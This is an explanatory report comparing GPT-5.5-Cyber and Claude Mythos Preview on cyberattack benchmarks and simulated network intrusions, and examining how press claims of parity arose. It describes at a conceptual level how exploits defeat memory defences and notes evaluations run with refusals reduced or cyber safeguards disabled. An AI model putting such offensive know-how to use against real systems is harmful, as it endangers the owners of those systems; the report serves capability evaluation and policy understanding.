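# GPT-5.5-Cyber and Claude Mythos Preview: how the two models compared on cyberattack benchmarks

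## What are the two models, and how is an AI's hacking ability tested?

Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber are large language models with strong skills in finding and exploiting software flaws. In the spring of 2026, each company offered its model as a gated model, available only to users the company had approved. Press reports soon described the two as roughly on par at hacking. To judge that comparison, readers need to know what each model is and how testers measure hacking ability.

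### The two models

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model, on 7 April 2026. The company did not set out to teach it hacking. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* that its security skills emerged from general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), its report on tests of the model, those skills were the main reason the company withheld the model from general release. Anthropic said its Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for handling dangerous models, had not required the decision. It gave the model to selected organisations for defensive work under a programme called Project Glasswing. In the launch announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic wrote that it did not plan to make Mythos Preview generally available, but hoped to offer models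 of the same class widely once it had safeguards that could block their most dangerous outputs.

On 23 April OpenAI released GPT-5.5, also a general-purpose model, to paying users of ChatGPT and its coding tool, Codex. In *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026) the company rated the model's cybersecurity ability "High" on its internal risk scale, below the top level, "Critical". It added stricter automatic filters on security requests and warned that some users might find them annoying at first.

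GPT-5.5-Cyber followed on 7 May, in a limited preview for defenders of critical infrastructure. *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) describes the model as "primarily trained to be more permissive on security-related tasks". OpenAI did not intend a large gain in ability over GPT-5.5, and did not expect the new model to beat it on every security test.

OpenAI illustrated the difference with a published flaw in React, a widely used toolkit for building websites. Ordinary GPT-5.5 refused to write a working demonstration of the flaw. OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber programme gives verified defenders models that refuse fewer security requests. Under that programme, GPT-5.5 wrote the demonstration but would not aim it at a live machine. GPT-5.5-Cyber also wrote software to aim it at a live machine, and tested it on a local test service.

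Test results for GPT-5.5 are therefore a fair guide to GPT-5.5-Cyber, provided that refusals did not lower the scores. A model gets no credit for a task it refuses, however capable it is. For this reason, OpenAI gave two versions of GPT-5.5 to the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that tested both companies' models for hacking ability. One version represented the launch model, and the other refused less often.

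Each such saved version of a model is a checkpoint. Companies save many checkpoints during training, and one model name can cover several of differing strength. In *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, distinguishes an early checkpoint of Mythos Preview from the much stronger version that Glasswing participants received in April. Some of the published tests used the early checkpoint.

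### Finding a flaw and exploiting it

A vulnerability is a software flaw that lets someone make the software do something it should not. An exploit is code or input that uses a vulnerability to gain access or control. Finding vulnerabilities and writing exploits are separate skills. The buffer overflow, a classic kind of flaw, illustrates the difference.

Suppose a program sets aside 20 characters of memory for a user's name, then copies in whatever the user types without checking its length. A 30-character name will overwrite the memory next to that space. Someone who notices the missing check in the code has found a vulnerability. A very long name may well crash the program, which would prove that the flaw is real. Security researchers call such an input a proof of concept.

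Crashing a program is a nuisance, sometimes a serious one, but it does not give an attacker control. For that, the surplus characters have to overwrite something important, such as the program's record of which instruction to run next, in a way that suits the attacker. Modern systems are designed to make this difficult. *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) describes two common defences. One shuffles the layout of memory so that an attacker cannot predict where anything is, and the other places a secret value in memory that reveals an overflow when it changes. To get past such defences, an attacker usually has to gain control in stages, perhaps first the ability to read memory, then to write to it, and finally to run code.

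An attack requires both finding a flaw and exploiting it, and many flaws are of little use to an attacker. For example, Mythos Preview found a 16-year-old error in FFmpeg, a library that handles video for many online services. A specially made video can trigger the error, which writes a few bytes to the wrong part of memory, but Carlini and colleagues thought it would be hard to turn this into a working exploit. The two skills can also develop at different speeds. A month before the Mythos announcement, Anthropic had judged its previous best model, Claude Opus 4.6, to be far better at finding and fixing vulnerabilities than at exploiting them.

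A programmer defending the software can add the missing length check without writing an exploit, although exploits help show which of many flaws to fix first.

Vulnerabilities also differ in who knows about them. A zero-day vulnerability is one that the software's developers have not yet discovered, while an N-day vulnerability is publicly known but many users have not yet installed the fix. Benchmarks rely heavily on old, repaired flaws because the testers need to know the right answer. But a model's training data may include a description of the flaw, which Carlini and colleagues gave as a reason for turning to zero-days in their own work.

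### Capture-the-flag tasks

A language model by itself only produces text. To attack anything, it needs a scaffold, which is software that passes the model's commands to a computer and returns the results so that the model can decide what to try next. Carlini and colleagues used a simple one. They put a program and its source code in a container, a sealed-off computing environment with no internet connection. They then started Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, and asked it in a short paragraph to find a security vulnerability. The model read the code, ran the program to check its guesses, and finished with either a bug report or a statement that it had found nothing.

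The oldest test in this comparison, the capture-the-flag (CTF) task, comes from human hacking competitions. The model receives a target, such as a website or a compiled program, and a set of hacking tools. It must find and exploit a weakness to retrieve a hidden string called a flag, and it succeeds if it submits the correct flag. OpenAI's tasks include breaking into web applications, taking programs apart to see how they work, and defeating encryption. AISI sorts its tasks into four levels of difficulty: technical non-expert, apprentice, practitioner and expert.

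There is little room to dispute whether a model has found the flag, but these puzzles are limited by their size. The AI Security Institute cautioned in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* that even its expert tasks test specific skills in isolation, whereas a real attack can require dozens of steps across several machines.

### Tests on known vulnerabilities

Other benchmarks replace the puzzles with flaws that programmers have already found and fixed in real software. The largest in this comparison is CyberGym (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025), which contains 1,507 vulnerabilities from 188 open-source projects. In its standard form, the model receives a written description of a flaw and the source code from before the fix, and it must produce a proof of concept, an input that triggers the flaw. The testers run that input on the old and fixed versions of the program,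 and the model succeeds if only the old one crashes. Both versions contain sanitizers, extra checks that stop a program as soon as it misuses memory, so even a small overflow registers as a crash.

This rule is easy to apply, but it can credit a model for hitting the wrong flaw. Ding and Wu (2026), in *On the Reliability of CyberGym Evaluation*, give an example from HarfBuzz, a library that arranges text on screen. The intended flaw was in the code that reads one kind of font table. The Chinese model GLM-5.3 instead triggered a missing check elsewhere in the font-reading code, and it passed because the repaired version happened to fix that as well. Across a full run by GLM-5.3, Ding and Wu judged that about 7% of the passes had hit something other than the intended flaw, though an AI model did much of the reviewing and they want independent checks of its verdicts. The rule can also deny credit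 for a correct input, which may crash both versions if the original repair was incomplete.

CyberGym tests only whether a model can trigger a flaw. Two benchmarks from May 2026 test the harder half of the work, which comes after that.

In ExploitGym, the model starts with the source code of a vulnerable program, a description of the flaw and an input that triggers it. It must turn that input into an exploit that runs code with privileges it should not have. Each target holds a freshly generated flag that only such code can reach. If the model captures the flag, a second AI agent then reviews the attempt and rejects it if the model used an easier route than the intended flaw. The 898 tasks cover ordinary programs, the Linux kernel (the core of the operating system that runs most servers) and V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. In the main comparison, the testers switched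 off the standard defences.

ExploitBench is narrower and keeps the defences on. Lee and Brumley (2026), in *ExploitBench*, chose 41 flaws in V8 and gave each model the repair along with a description, but no input that triggers the flaw. They objected to treating exploitation as a matter of pass or fail, and so they score it as a ladder of 16 capabilities in five tiers. A model climbs by:

- reaching the faulty code;
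- triggering the flaw;
- gaining control over memory inside V8's sandbox, a walled-off area meant to contain any damage;
- gaining control over memory outside the sandbox;
- taking over the running program.

Grading software checks every rung automatically. To test whether an exploit can read memory, for instance, the software hides a random number there and compares it with what the exploit returns. Lee and Brumley gave every model the same six tools, then ran a separate trial with each maker's own scaffold, because a scaffold can help a model reach a higher rung.

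In their standard form, all of these benchmarks point the model towards a flaw that somebody else has found, so they do little to measure how well it finds flaws on its own. As of June 2026, Epoch AI knew of no benchmark for finding vulnerabilities in source code on which the best models still had room to improve.

### Cyber ranges

A cyber range is a simulated computer network in which a model must carry out a multi-step attack. The model gets a connection to the network, tools and an objective, and must work out the route itself. AISI built the two ranges most relevant to this comparison. The Last Ones simulates a 32-step attack on a corporate network, which AISI estimates would take a human about 20 hours. According to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), the steps fall into nine milestones and lead to the theft of data from a protected internal database. The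 model has to steal passwords or other credentials and move from one machine to the next. Cooling Tower simulates a 7-step attack on an industrial control system.

Full success means completing the whole chain. AISI also reports the average number of steps a model completes, which distinguishes a model that stalls at the start from one that nearly finishes.

Ranges are closer to real intrusions than the other tests are, but AISI's are easier targets than a well-run company. They have no active defenders, and a model is not penalised for actions that would set off security alerts. The attacker also starts with access to the network, which a real intruder would first have to obtain. OpenAI has its own set of 15 ranges, one of which temporarily locks the model out if it triggers too many defences at once.

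### Attempts, limits and ceilings

A model's score can vary with the number of attempts it gets at each task. Pass@1 is the share of tasks that a model solves in a single attempt, which testers usually estimate by averaging over several attempts. Pass@5 is the share that it solves in at least one of five attempts. If a model has a chance *p* of solving a task each time, and the attempts are independent, its chance of solving it at least once in five is 1 − (1 − *p*)⁵. When *p* is 30%, this is about 83%. But a model that always solves three tasks out of ten and never solves the other seven scores 30% on both measures. A wide gap between the two scores is therefore a sign that the model is unreliable or that some of its successes are due to luck.

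Which figure matters more depends on the attacker. An attacker who can keep trying needs only one success, but one who has to stay unnoticed may get only one chance. OpenAI uses pass@1 on one of its tests for a similar reason, saying that consistent success could help a model evade defences that look for large numbers of attempts.

Testers must also decide when to stop an attempt. AISI sets a token budget, which limits how many tokens (pieces of words) a model may read and write in one attempt. It allowed up to 50 million tokens for its harder CTF tasks and 100 million for its ranges, and found that results were still improving at those limits. Its scores therefore understate what a model could do for someone willing to pay for more tokens. ExploitGym instead has a two-hour time limit. Lee and Brumley criticised this because a model that runs on slow or busy servers gets less done in two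 hours. They noted that some models in ExploitGym took roughly eight times as many turns as others. Their own limit is 300 turns, each with one round of thinking and one use of a tool.

A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so close to the maximum that it no longer separates them, even if one is much stronger. The practical maximum may be well below 100%, because some tasks are faulty or impossible. Epoch AI put CyberGym's ceiling at 95% because it judged about one in twenty descriptions too vague, and it suspected the true ceiling was lower. The ExploitGym paper estimates that only 60–70% of the software flaws in the benchmark let an attacker run code at all with the standard defences off, so even a perfect model would fail about a third of the tasks.

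## Who said the two models were on par, and on what evidence?

The comparison began with a test of GPT-5.5, a different model from GPT-5.5-Cyber. On 30 April 2026, a week after OpenAI released GPT-5.5, AISI announced that the model was the second, after Mythos Preview, to complete a simulated attack on a corporate network from start to finish. The same day, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced GPT-5.5-Cyber in a post that the technology site Neowin reprinted. Altman called the model "a frontier cybersecurity model" and said it would start reaching critical defenders within days.

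People soon confused GPT-5.5 with GPT-5.5-Cyber. On 1 May David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI and crypto czar, reposted AISI's thread about GPT-5.5. According to Lokmat Times' *AI is changing cyber offense and defense*, Sacks wrote that Mythos was "not magic" and that GPT-5.5-Cyber could now do the same. But AISI's result was for GPT-5.5, and GPT-5.5-Cyber was not released until six days later.

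### From "nearly as good" to "on par"

Axios, an American news site, named the models correctly in its first report, *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers*, published on 5 May. It described GPT-5.5 as nearly as good as Mythos Preview at finding and exploiting software bugs. It based this on AISI's results, in which GPT-5.5 completed the network attack in two of ten runs, compared with three of ten for Mythos Preview, and did better on CTF tasks.

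"Nearly as good" was a fair description of those scores. One extra success in ten runs is little evidence of a real difference, since two models that each had a one-in-four chance of finishing would end up with different totals about four times out of five. But "finding and exploiting software bugs" covered more than AISI had tested. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) explains that AISI built its ranges around weaknesses common in working networks, such as unpatched software, misconfigured machines and reused passwords. A model can finish such a range without discovering any previously unknown flaw. The system card also notes GPT-5.5's "limited performance" in other tests of finding and exploiting novel vulnerabilities.

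The Decoder, an AI news site, described the same results in stronger terms. Its headline was *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, and it described the two models as on par. AISI's figures are also consistent with that description, since the gap between the models on expert CTF tasks was within the margin of error. Both outlets were writing about GPT-5.5, not GPT-5.5-Cyber.

On 7 May, OpenAI opened GPT-5.5-Cyber to vetted defenders. In Axios' *OpenAI makes its Mythos rival more widely available to cyber defenders*, a "source familiar with GPT-5.5-Cyber's abilities" said the model was roughly on par with Mythos. Axios did not name the source's employer, say which tests the source had in mind or report any scores.

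The source may have had good grounds. OpenAI wrote that GPT-5.5-Cyber had already helped early testers automate mock attacks on critical systems and confirm serious vulnerabilities, and it promised a technical account later. Someone close to that work would have known things the public did not. But someone at OpenAI would also have had a reason to promote the model, and readers could not tell what kind of source this was.

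Axios added that one major recent test had put Mythos narrowly ahead, but didn't name the test. It probably meant AISI's network simulation, because the article later gives that simulation's three-to-two result. If so, the only test Axios cited to support the claim about GPT-5.5-Cyber was a test of GPT-5.5.

The Decoder then reported the claim in *OpenAI opens GPT-5.5-Cyber to vetted security researchers*. The body of the article attributes it to Axios's source and describes it as a comparison of skill at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. The short summary at the top mentions neither Axios nor the source and says that GPT-5.5-Cyber "performs roughly on par with Anthropic's Mythos in cyberattack benchmarks". The only benchmark results in the article are AISI's, which are correctly given as results for GPT-5.5. The summary seems to have merged one person's opinion of GPT-5.5-Cyber with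 AISI's scores for GPT-5.5 into a single finding that nobody had published.

Other writers kept to the better-supported claim. On 13 May, Bruce Schneier, a well-known security expert, pointed readers to AISI's results under the heading *OpenAI's GPT-5.5 is as Good as Mythos at Finding Security Vulnerabilities*. He correctly named the model as GPT-5.5 and noted that it was generally available. But like Axios, he treated AISI's tests as a measure of how well the models find vulnerabilities, though the tests also cover other skills.

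### Did anyone test GPT-5.5-Cyber in May?

OpenAI said the two models were on par on CyberGym and charted the result in its 7 May announcement. SoftwareReviews' *GPT-5.5-Cyber*, a briefing for IT managers, gives the scores as 81.9% for GPT-5.5-Cyber, 81.8% for GPT-5.5 and 73.1% for Claude Opus 4.7, a less capable Anthropic model than Mythos Preview. *OpenAI released a comparison of GPT‑5.5 model versions for cybersecurity tasks* (2026), by the security company Positive Technologies, lists OpenAI's older GPT-5.4 as the fourth model in the comparison. The press also reported the 81.9% score, for instance in SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI introduces GPT‑5.5‑Cyber for high-impact cybersecurity research* (2026).

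OpenAI left Mythos Preview out of the chart. SoftwareReviews pointed out that Mythos Preview had scored 83% on CyberGym, slightly more than either version of GPT-5.5. OpenAI did not mention Anthropic or Mythos in the text of the announcement, so it claimed a lead over Opus 4.7 but made no claim, of parity or otherwise, about Mythos Preview. SoftwareReviews thought OpenAI was playing down the comparison. A more ordinary explanation is that OpenAI left Mythos Preview out because GPT-5.5-Cyber would no longer have ranked first.

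This chart is the best published evidence from May on the Cyber model itself, and it supports rough parity, with Mythos Preview about one point ahead. It would also fit Axios's remark about a major test. But CyberGym tests only whether a model can trigger known flaws, so similar scores don't show which model is better at discovering flaws, writing exploits or working its way through a network.

At least one outside company, the security vendor Palo Alto Networks, also used GPT-5.5-Cyber in May. It tried the model alongside Mythos and Opus 4.7, according to its *Defender's Guide to the Frontier AI Impact on Cybersecurity* (2026). Axios' *Palo Alto Networks says new AI models found 7x more vulnerabilities* (2026) reports 75 vulnerabilities in the company's own products, but that total combines the results from OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, so it doesn't show which model found more.

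One hint suggests that the AI Security Institute (AISI) also tested GPT-5.5-Cyber. AISI published new results on 13 May in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, including a chart of how far each model got through The Last Ones. The Decoder reproduced the chart in *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations* and used the name GPT-5.5-Cyber in both the caption and the image description. If The Decoder took that name from a label in the chart, then AISI did test the Cyber model.

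A slip is more likely. AISI wrote "GPT-5.5" throughout its text, including in the sentence reporting the result for The Last Ones and in a footnote on individual tasks. CyberScoop, a cybersecurity news site, also used "GPT-5.5" in its report on the findings. The Decoder used the same name for AISI's other chart in the same article.

GPT-5.5's score on The Last Ones rose between publications. OpenAI reported one success in ten attempts in the system card, while AISI reported two in ten on 30 April and three in ten on 13 May. The rise could be due to a different checkpoint or to chance, given so few attempts. In the 13 May post, AISI mentioned a newer checkpoint only for Mythos Preview.

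Later scores for GPT-5.5-Cyber don't help in judging the claim Axios's source made on 7 May, because they belong to a different checkpoint. OpenAI released an updated model under the same name on 22 June. It scored 85.6% on CyberGym, ahead of Anthropic's newer Mythos 5 at 83.8%, according to Axios's *White House quiet on OpenAI's Mythos-like model* (2026).

### Can GPT-5.5's scores stand in for GPT-5.5-Cyber's?

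Apart from the CyberGym chart and the unnamed source, the case for parity is an inference. AISI found GPT-5.5 close to Mythos Preview, and OpenAI described GPT-5.5-Cyber as much the same model with fewer refusals, so GPT-5.5-Cyber should also be close to Mythos Preview. This inference is reasonable, and Axios's source may have reached the same view this way, but it could be wrong for several reasons.

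The evidence that GPT-5.5-Cyber is about as capable as GPT-5.5 is fairly strong. OpenAI had said that it did not intend the Cyber preview to be much more capable than GPT-5.5. Companies seldom undersell a new product, although OpenAI had some reason to sound modest while the White House was discussing controls on such models. The two models' CyberGym scores are consistent with OpenAI's statement, since they differ by 0.1 percentage points, or one or two tasks out of 1,507.

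Still, OpenAI was stating an aim, and training a model to be more permissive could have made it slightly worse at something else. CyberGym would not necessarily reveal this, since each task concerns a single flaw, whereas The Last Ones requires a model to sustain a plan over 32 steps. If GPT-5.5-Cyber were worse than GPT-5.5 at long attacks, AISI's scores for GPT-5.5 would overstate GPT-5.5-Cyber's ability.

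The scores could instead understate how well GPT-5.5-Cyber would do if GPT-5.5 refused some of AISI's tasks. OpenAI did not say in the system card whether AISI's scores came from the launch checkpoint or the one that refused less often.

The American government's testers, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, received the same kinds of checkpoint. OpenAI said their experts tested the launch version for hacking skills and switched to the other checkpoint when it refused. If AISI did the same, refusals barely lowered GPT-5.5's scores. GPT-5.5 also solved all of AISI's easier tasks, which a model that often refused to hack could not have done, though it might have refused more often on the hardest ones.

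In a later report on two newer OpenAI models, *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), the AI Security Institute (AISI) said explicitly that it had tested them with their cyber safeguards disabled.

Even if the two models were equally capable, customers might not have been able to do as much with GPT-5.5-Cyber. Axios reported that OpenAI would still block even the most trusted defenders from certain tasks, including credential theft. The Last Ones, the attack that AISI's copy of GPT-5.5 completed, involves stealing credentials, so a defender using GPT-5.5-Cyber might have been unable to repeat it unless OpenAI made an exception for authorised tests.

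The evidence that the models were on par is weakest for Mythos Preview, because the scores that Axios cited on 5 and 7 May came from an early checkpoint. On 13 May the AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that a newer checkpoint had completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts, twice as many as GPT-5.5, and had also completed Cooling Tower, which no model had done before. Ten attempts is a small sample, but the gap between the models was now more than one run. Even if GPT-5.5-Cyber was exactly as capable as GPT-5.5, AISI's early results showed only that it was close to a weaker version of Mythos Preview than the one The Decoder said Anthropic's partners had.

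## How did they score on single hacking tasks?

In AISI's results of 30 April, GPT-5.5 succeeded in 71.4% of its attempts at the hardest capture-the-flag tasks, and Mythos Preview in 68.6%. Axios reported this lead, but it probably amounts to three more successes in 105 attempts, and figures published earlier in April put Mythos Preview ahead.

### What the tasks involve

AISI's suite had 95 CTF tasks at the time, divided into four tiers by how much experience a person would need. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) defines the tiers. The lowest, "technical non-expert", suits someone like a data analyst, who is used to computers but knows little about security. Apprentice tasks require roughly one to three years of security experience, practitioner tasks three to ten, and expert tasks more than ten.

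AISI built the advanced tasks with two security companies, Crystal Peak Security and Irregular. According to The Decoder, the tasks include reverse engineering (working out what a program does without seeing its source code), writing exploits for various memory flaws, breaking encryption, and unpacking malware whose author scrambled the code to hide its purpose. An Ars Technica report excerpted in Slashdot's *GPT-5.5 Matches Heavily Hyped Mythos Preview In New Cybersecurity Tests* (2026) describes one particularly hard task, in which the model had to build a disassembler, a tool that turns a compiled program back into readable instructions, and use it to decode a program written in Rust. GPT-5.5 finished in 10 minutes and 22 seconds, at a cost of $1.73.

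Each model gets five attempts at every task. The limit is 50 million tokens for practitioner and expert tasks and 2.5 million for the two easier tiers. AISI chose the larger budget because models in its March 2026 study, *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, solved about 8% of the tasks only after the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. The longer attempts cost about $10 each on average, and all cost less than $60.

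*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* tested ten models, including Mythos Preview but not GPT-5.5, and found that all ten models' scores were still rising at 50 million tokens. The models received feedback on whether they had solved a task, but no credit or hints for partial progress.

### A lead of three successes

The Decoder reported that every leading model had been fully solving the basic tasks since at least February 2026, and that GPT-5.5 scored 99% on the practitioner tasks. Any difference between GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview would therefore show up mainly in the expert tier.

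| Model | Expert pass@1, 30 April | Successes in 105 attempts (inferred) | Expert pass@1 published earlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 71.4% | 75 | 66.7% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 68.6% | 72 | 73% |
| GPT-5.4 | 52.4% | 55 | 52.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 48.6% | 51 | none |

The counts in the third column are inferred from the percentages, which fit an expert tier of 21 tasks tried five times each. The best evidence for 21 tasks is the pass@5 scores in OpenAI's system card. GPT-5.5 solved 90.5% of the expert tasks at least once in five attempts, with a margin of error of 12.9 percentage points. GPT-5.4 solved 71.4%, with a margin of 19.8 points. Those scores match 19 and 15 tasks out of 21.

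These two scores would also match 38 and 30 out of 42, but the margins of error rule that out. A common formula for the 95% margin of error on a share *p* of *n* tasks is 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/(*n* − 1)). With 21 tasks, it gives exactly the two margins that OpenAI printed, while with 42 it gives only about 9 and 14 points. All four scores from 30 April also correspond to a whole number of successes out of 105, the total for five attempts at each of 21 tasks.

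If this is right, GPT-5.5 succeeded 75 times and Mythos Preview 72 times. Each expert task is worth 4.8 percentage points, so a single task that GPT-5.5 always solved and Mythos Preview never did would more than account for the 2.9-point gap.

The margin of error is also wide. OpenAI gave GPT-5.5's earlier pass@1 score as 66.7%, plus or minus 15.9 points. The margin would be about 9 points if all 105 attempts were independent, but a model tends to solve some tasks nearly every time and others almost never, so a fifth attempt at the same task adds much less information than a first attempt at a new one.

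The scores still show that the two new models were clearly better at these tasks than their predecessors, though they don't show which of the two was better. GPT-5.5 had 20 more successes than GPT-5.4, and Mythos Preview had 21 more than Opus 4.7. Both gaps are far too large to be due to luck on repeated attempts.

### The earlier scores

Earlier in April, the AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that Mythos Preview succeeded on expert tasks 73% of the time, which would be 77 successes in 105 attempts. OpenAI's figure of 66.7% for GPT-5.5 would be 70 successes, seven fewer. That fits OpenAI's statement that GPT-5.5 had the second-highest pass@1 score of any model AISI had tested, although OpenAI did not name the top model. AISI also reported that no model could complete any expert task before April 2025.

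By 30 April, GPT-5.5 had apparently gained five successes and Mythos Preview had lost five. Neither company nor AISI seems to have explained the changes publicly. The simplest explanation is that AISI repeated some or all of the attempts. A rough calculation from OpenAI's margin of error suggests that repeating all 105 attempts with the same model would often change the total by four or five. Chance alone could therefore have produced both changes and the new ranking.

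AISI might instead have changed the tasks or the way it marked them. GPT-5.4's score is evidence against a change in the last week of April, because it was 52.4% in both OpenAI's system card of 23 April and the results of 30 April. AISI could still have made a change in the weeks before, when it first tested Mythos Preview. The number of tasks in the suite does vary between AISI's publications, from 71 in one paper to 96 in July.

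Different checkpoints could also explain the change in GPT-5.5's score. OpenAI had given AISI two, and switching to the one that refused less often could have raised the score. This explanation fits Mythos Preview less well, because its score fell even though the newer checkpoint that AISI later received was stronger. The 68.6% probably comes from the early checkpoint, which Epoch AI judged very close to GPT-5.5 in hacking ability.

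Mythos Preview may have been more consistent than GPT-5.5 on the expert tasks it could solve, while GPT-5.5 could solve at least as many of the tasks given five attempts. GPT-5.5 solved 19 of the 21 tasks at least once, the best pass@5 result AISI had seen. Its 70 successes therefore came from 95 attempts at those 19 tasks, a success rate of 74%. Mythos Preview's pass@5 score is not public, but it cannot have been higher than GPT-5.5's. If its 77 successes came from the same 21 tasks, they were spread over at most 19 of them, which gives a success rate of at least 81%. But this comparison depends on the earlier scores, and by 30 April Mythos Preview's lead on pass@1 had gone.

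The same calculation shows more clearly that GPT-5.5 scored higher than GPT-5.4 mainly because it could solve four more tasks. GPT-5.4 succeeded in 55 of 75 attempts at the 15 tasks it could solve, or 73%, almost the same rate as GPT-5.5. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* found a similar pattern across generations of models on AISI's CTF tasks. Newer models could solve more of the hard tasks, although they also became more reliable.

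### Measuring tasks in hours of human work

AISI also uses this kind of task to estimate a model's time horizon, the task length at which the model would succeed 80% of the time. A task's length is the time a human expert would need to complete it. AISI timed experts on more than a third of the tasks and relied on expert estimates for the rest. It then calculates the time horizon from how the model's success rate changes with task length. For example, AISI estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model from September 2025, had a time horizon of 16 minutes.

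For this measure, AISI limits every attempt to 2.5 million tokens, a twentieth of what it allows in its main CTF test. The fixed limit lets AISI compare new models with old ones. Without it, the latest models succeed so often that AISI cannot calculate a horizon.

Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 failed so few of the long tasks that AISI could say both models' time horizons were long but could not put a useful upper bound on either. A model's horizon here is the task length at which its success rate falls to 80%, so AISI needs tasks long enough for the model to start failing. The longest task in the suite takes an expert 12 hours, and only six take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt. GPT-5.5 solved five of them every time, and it solved the sixth every time once AISI removed the token limit.

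GPT-5.5 could do the sixth task but needed more tokens than Mythos Preview, so the result doesn't show that Mythos Preview is better at hacking. It may reflect a difference in efficiency, but one task is weak evidence, and the Mythos Preview result may have come from the newer checkpoint, which AISI had received by then.

The perfect scores on long tasks are surprising given the expert-tier results, where both models failed more than a quarter of their attempts with 20 times as many tokens. If the long tasks belong to the same suite, most of the failures must have been on tasks that take a human less than eight hours. AISI warns that human time is an inexact guide to how hard a task is for AI. A task may take a person all day because it involves a lot of patient work that a model can do quickly, while a shorter task may depend on an idea that the model fails to produce.

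### How fast time horizons were growing

AISI fits an exponential curve to the horizons of the best models over time and reports how long the horizon takes to double. In November 2025 it estimated 8 months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, measured from late 2024, when the first reasoning models appeared, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer. With the shorter doubling time, the horizon grows almost sixfold in a year instead of nearly threefold.

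Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then performed well above both curves. In May, AISI said it was unclear whether this was a one-off jump or the start of a faster trend.

The February estimate does not depend heavily on any one model, since leaving one out gives a figure between 4.1 and 5.0 months. The long tasks are a bigger weakness, because there are only six and AISI has few human timings for them. However, other groups have found similar rates with different tasks. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, measures time horizons in software engineering, and AISI calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months from its results since late 2024. Lyptus Research, an AI safety company, tested models on 291 security tasks with the help of ten professionals. Its doubling time was 5.7 months since 2024, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers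 find*. Lyptus used a 50% success rate and two million tokens, so its horizons are not directly comparable with AISI's, but the growth rates are close.

All of these rates depend on how many tokens the testers allow. In the Lyptus study, the horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex rose from 3.1 hours to 10.5 hours when the limit went from two million tokens to ten million. AISI's later analysis, *More compute, more capability*, found the same effect in AISI's own suite, where the horizon of frontier models was roughly 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens and roughly 14 hours with 50 million.

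The larger budget also makes progress look faster, because newer models gain more from extra tokens than older ones. For models released over the previous year, AISI's trend was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens. The Decoder reported a doubling every 40 to 50 days at that budget, compared with every 67 to 91 days at the smaller one. In May, the longest task in AISI's suite took 12 hours, so unless AISI has since added longer ones, the 14-hour estimate extrapolates beyond any task the models have attempted.

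## How did they do in simulated attacks on whole networks?

On AISI's simulated corporate network, GPT-5.5 did about as well as the first version of Mythos Preview that AISI tested. A newer version of Mythos Preview completed the attack twice as often as GPT-5.5. The newer version also completed a simulated attack on an industrial control system, which GPT-5.5 never did. But each model had only ten attempts, too few to show how large the difference was. These results, too, are for GPT-5.5 and not GPT-5.5-Cyber.

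### The two networks

The Last Ones has about 20 machines on four subnets (separate sections of a network). The model starts connected to the network but, as The Decoder noted, without any credentials.

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* summarises a 2026 paper by Folkerts and colleagues that describes the range. To reach the target database, the model has to steal credentials, move between machines, reverse-engineer software and establish further access. The nine milestones on AISI's chart run from initial reconnaissance to full control of the network.

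The steps form a chain, so a model that cannot get past one will rarely score on those after it. *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, a talk on how the institute builds these tests, describes two ways to measure partial progress. Testers can mark fixed points in the chain in advance, or have software read the logs and summarise where attempts get stuck. The speaker found the software summaries most useful for batches of hundreds or thousands of attempts.

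The model runs in a simple scaffold, where it alternates between reasoning and running commands. It uses Kali Linux, an operating system that comes with security tools, and AISI adds a few more. The budget of 100 million tokens, roughly 75 million English words, is far more than a model can process at once, so the scaffold condenses the record of earlier work during the attempt.

Cooling Tower has only seven steps but has proved harder. Its target is an industrial control system, which runs physical equipment such as the pumps and valves in a plant. To reach that equipment, the model first has to get through ordinary IT systems, and both GPT-5.5 and the early version of Mythos Preview got stuck there. Their failures are therefore little evidence of how well either model could attack the industrial equipment itself.

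### The results from April and May

No model had completed The Last Ones before Mythos Preview. The next best model at the time, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, completed half of the 32 steps on average. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.3-Codex did not finish it either.

| Published | Model | Completed The Last Ones | 95% interval for the success rate | Completed Cooling Tower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April | Mythos Preview, early checkpoint | 3 of 10 | 7–65% | never |
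| 23 April | GPT-5.5 | 1 of 10 | 0.3–45% | never |
| 30 April | GPT-5.5 | 2 of 10 | 3–56% | never |
| 13 May | Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | 6 of 10 | 26–88% | 3 of 10 |
| 13 May | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | 7–65% | never |

The 23 April figures come from OpenAI, and the rest come from AISI. Epoch AI lists every model except the newer Mythos Preview at zero out of ten on Cooling Tower.

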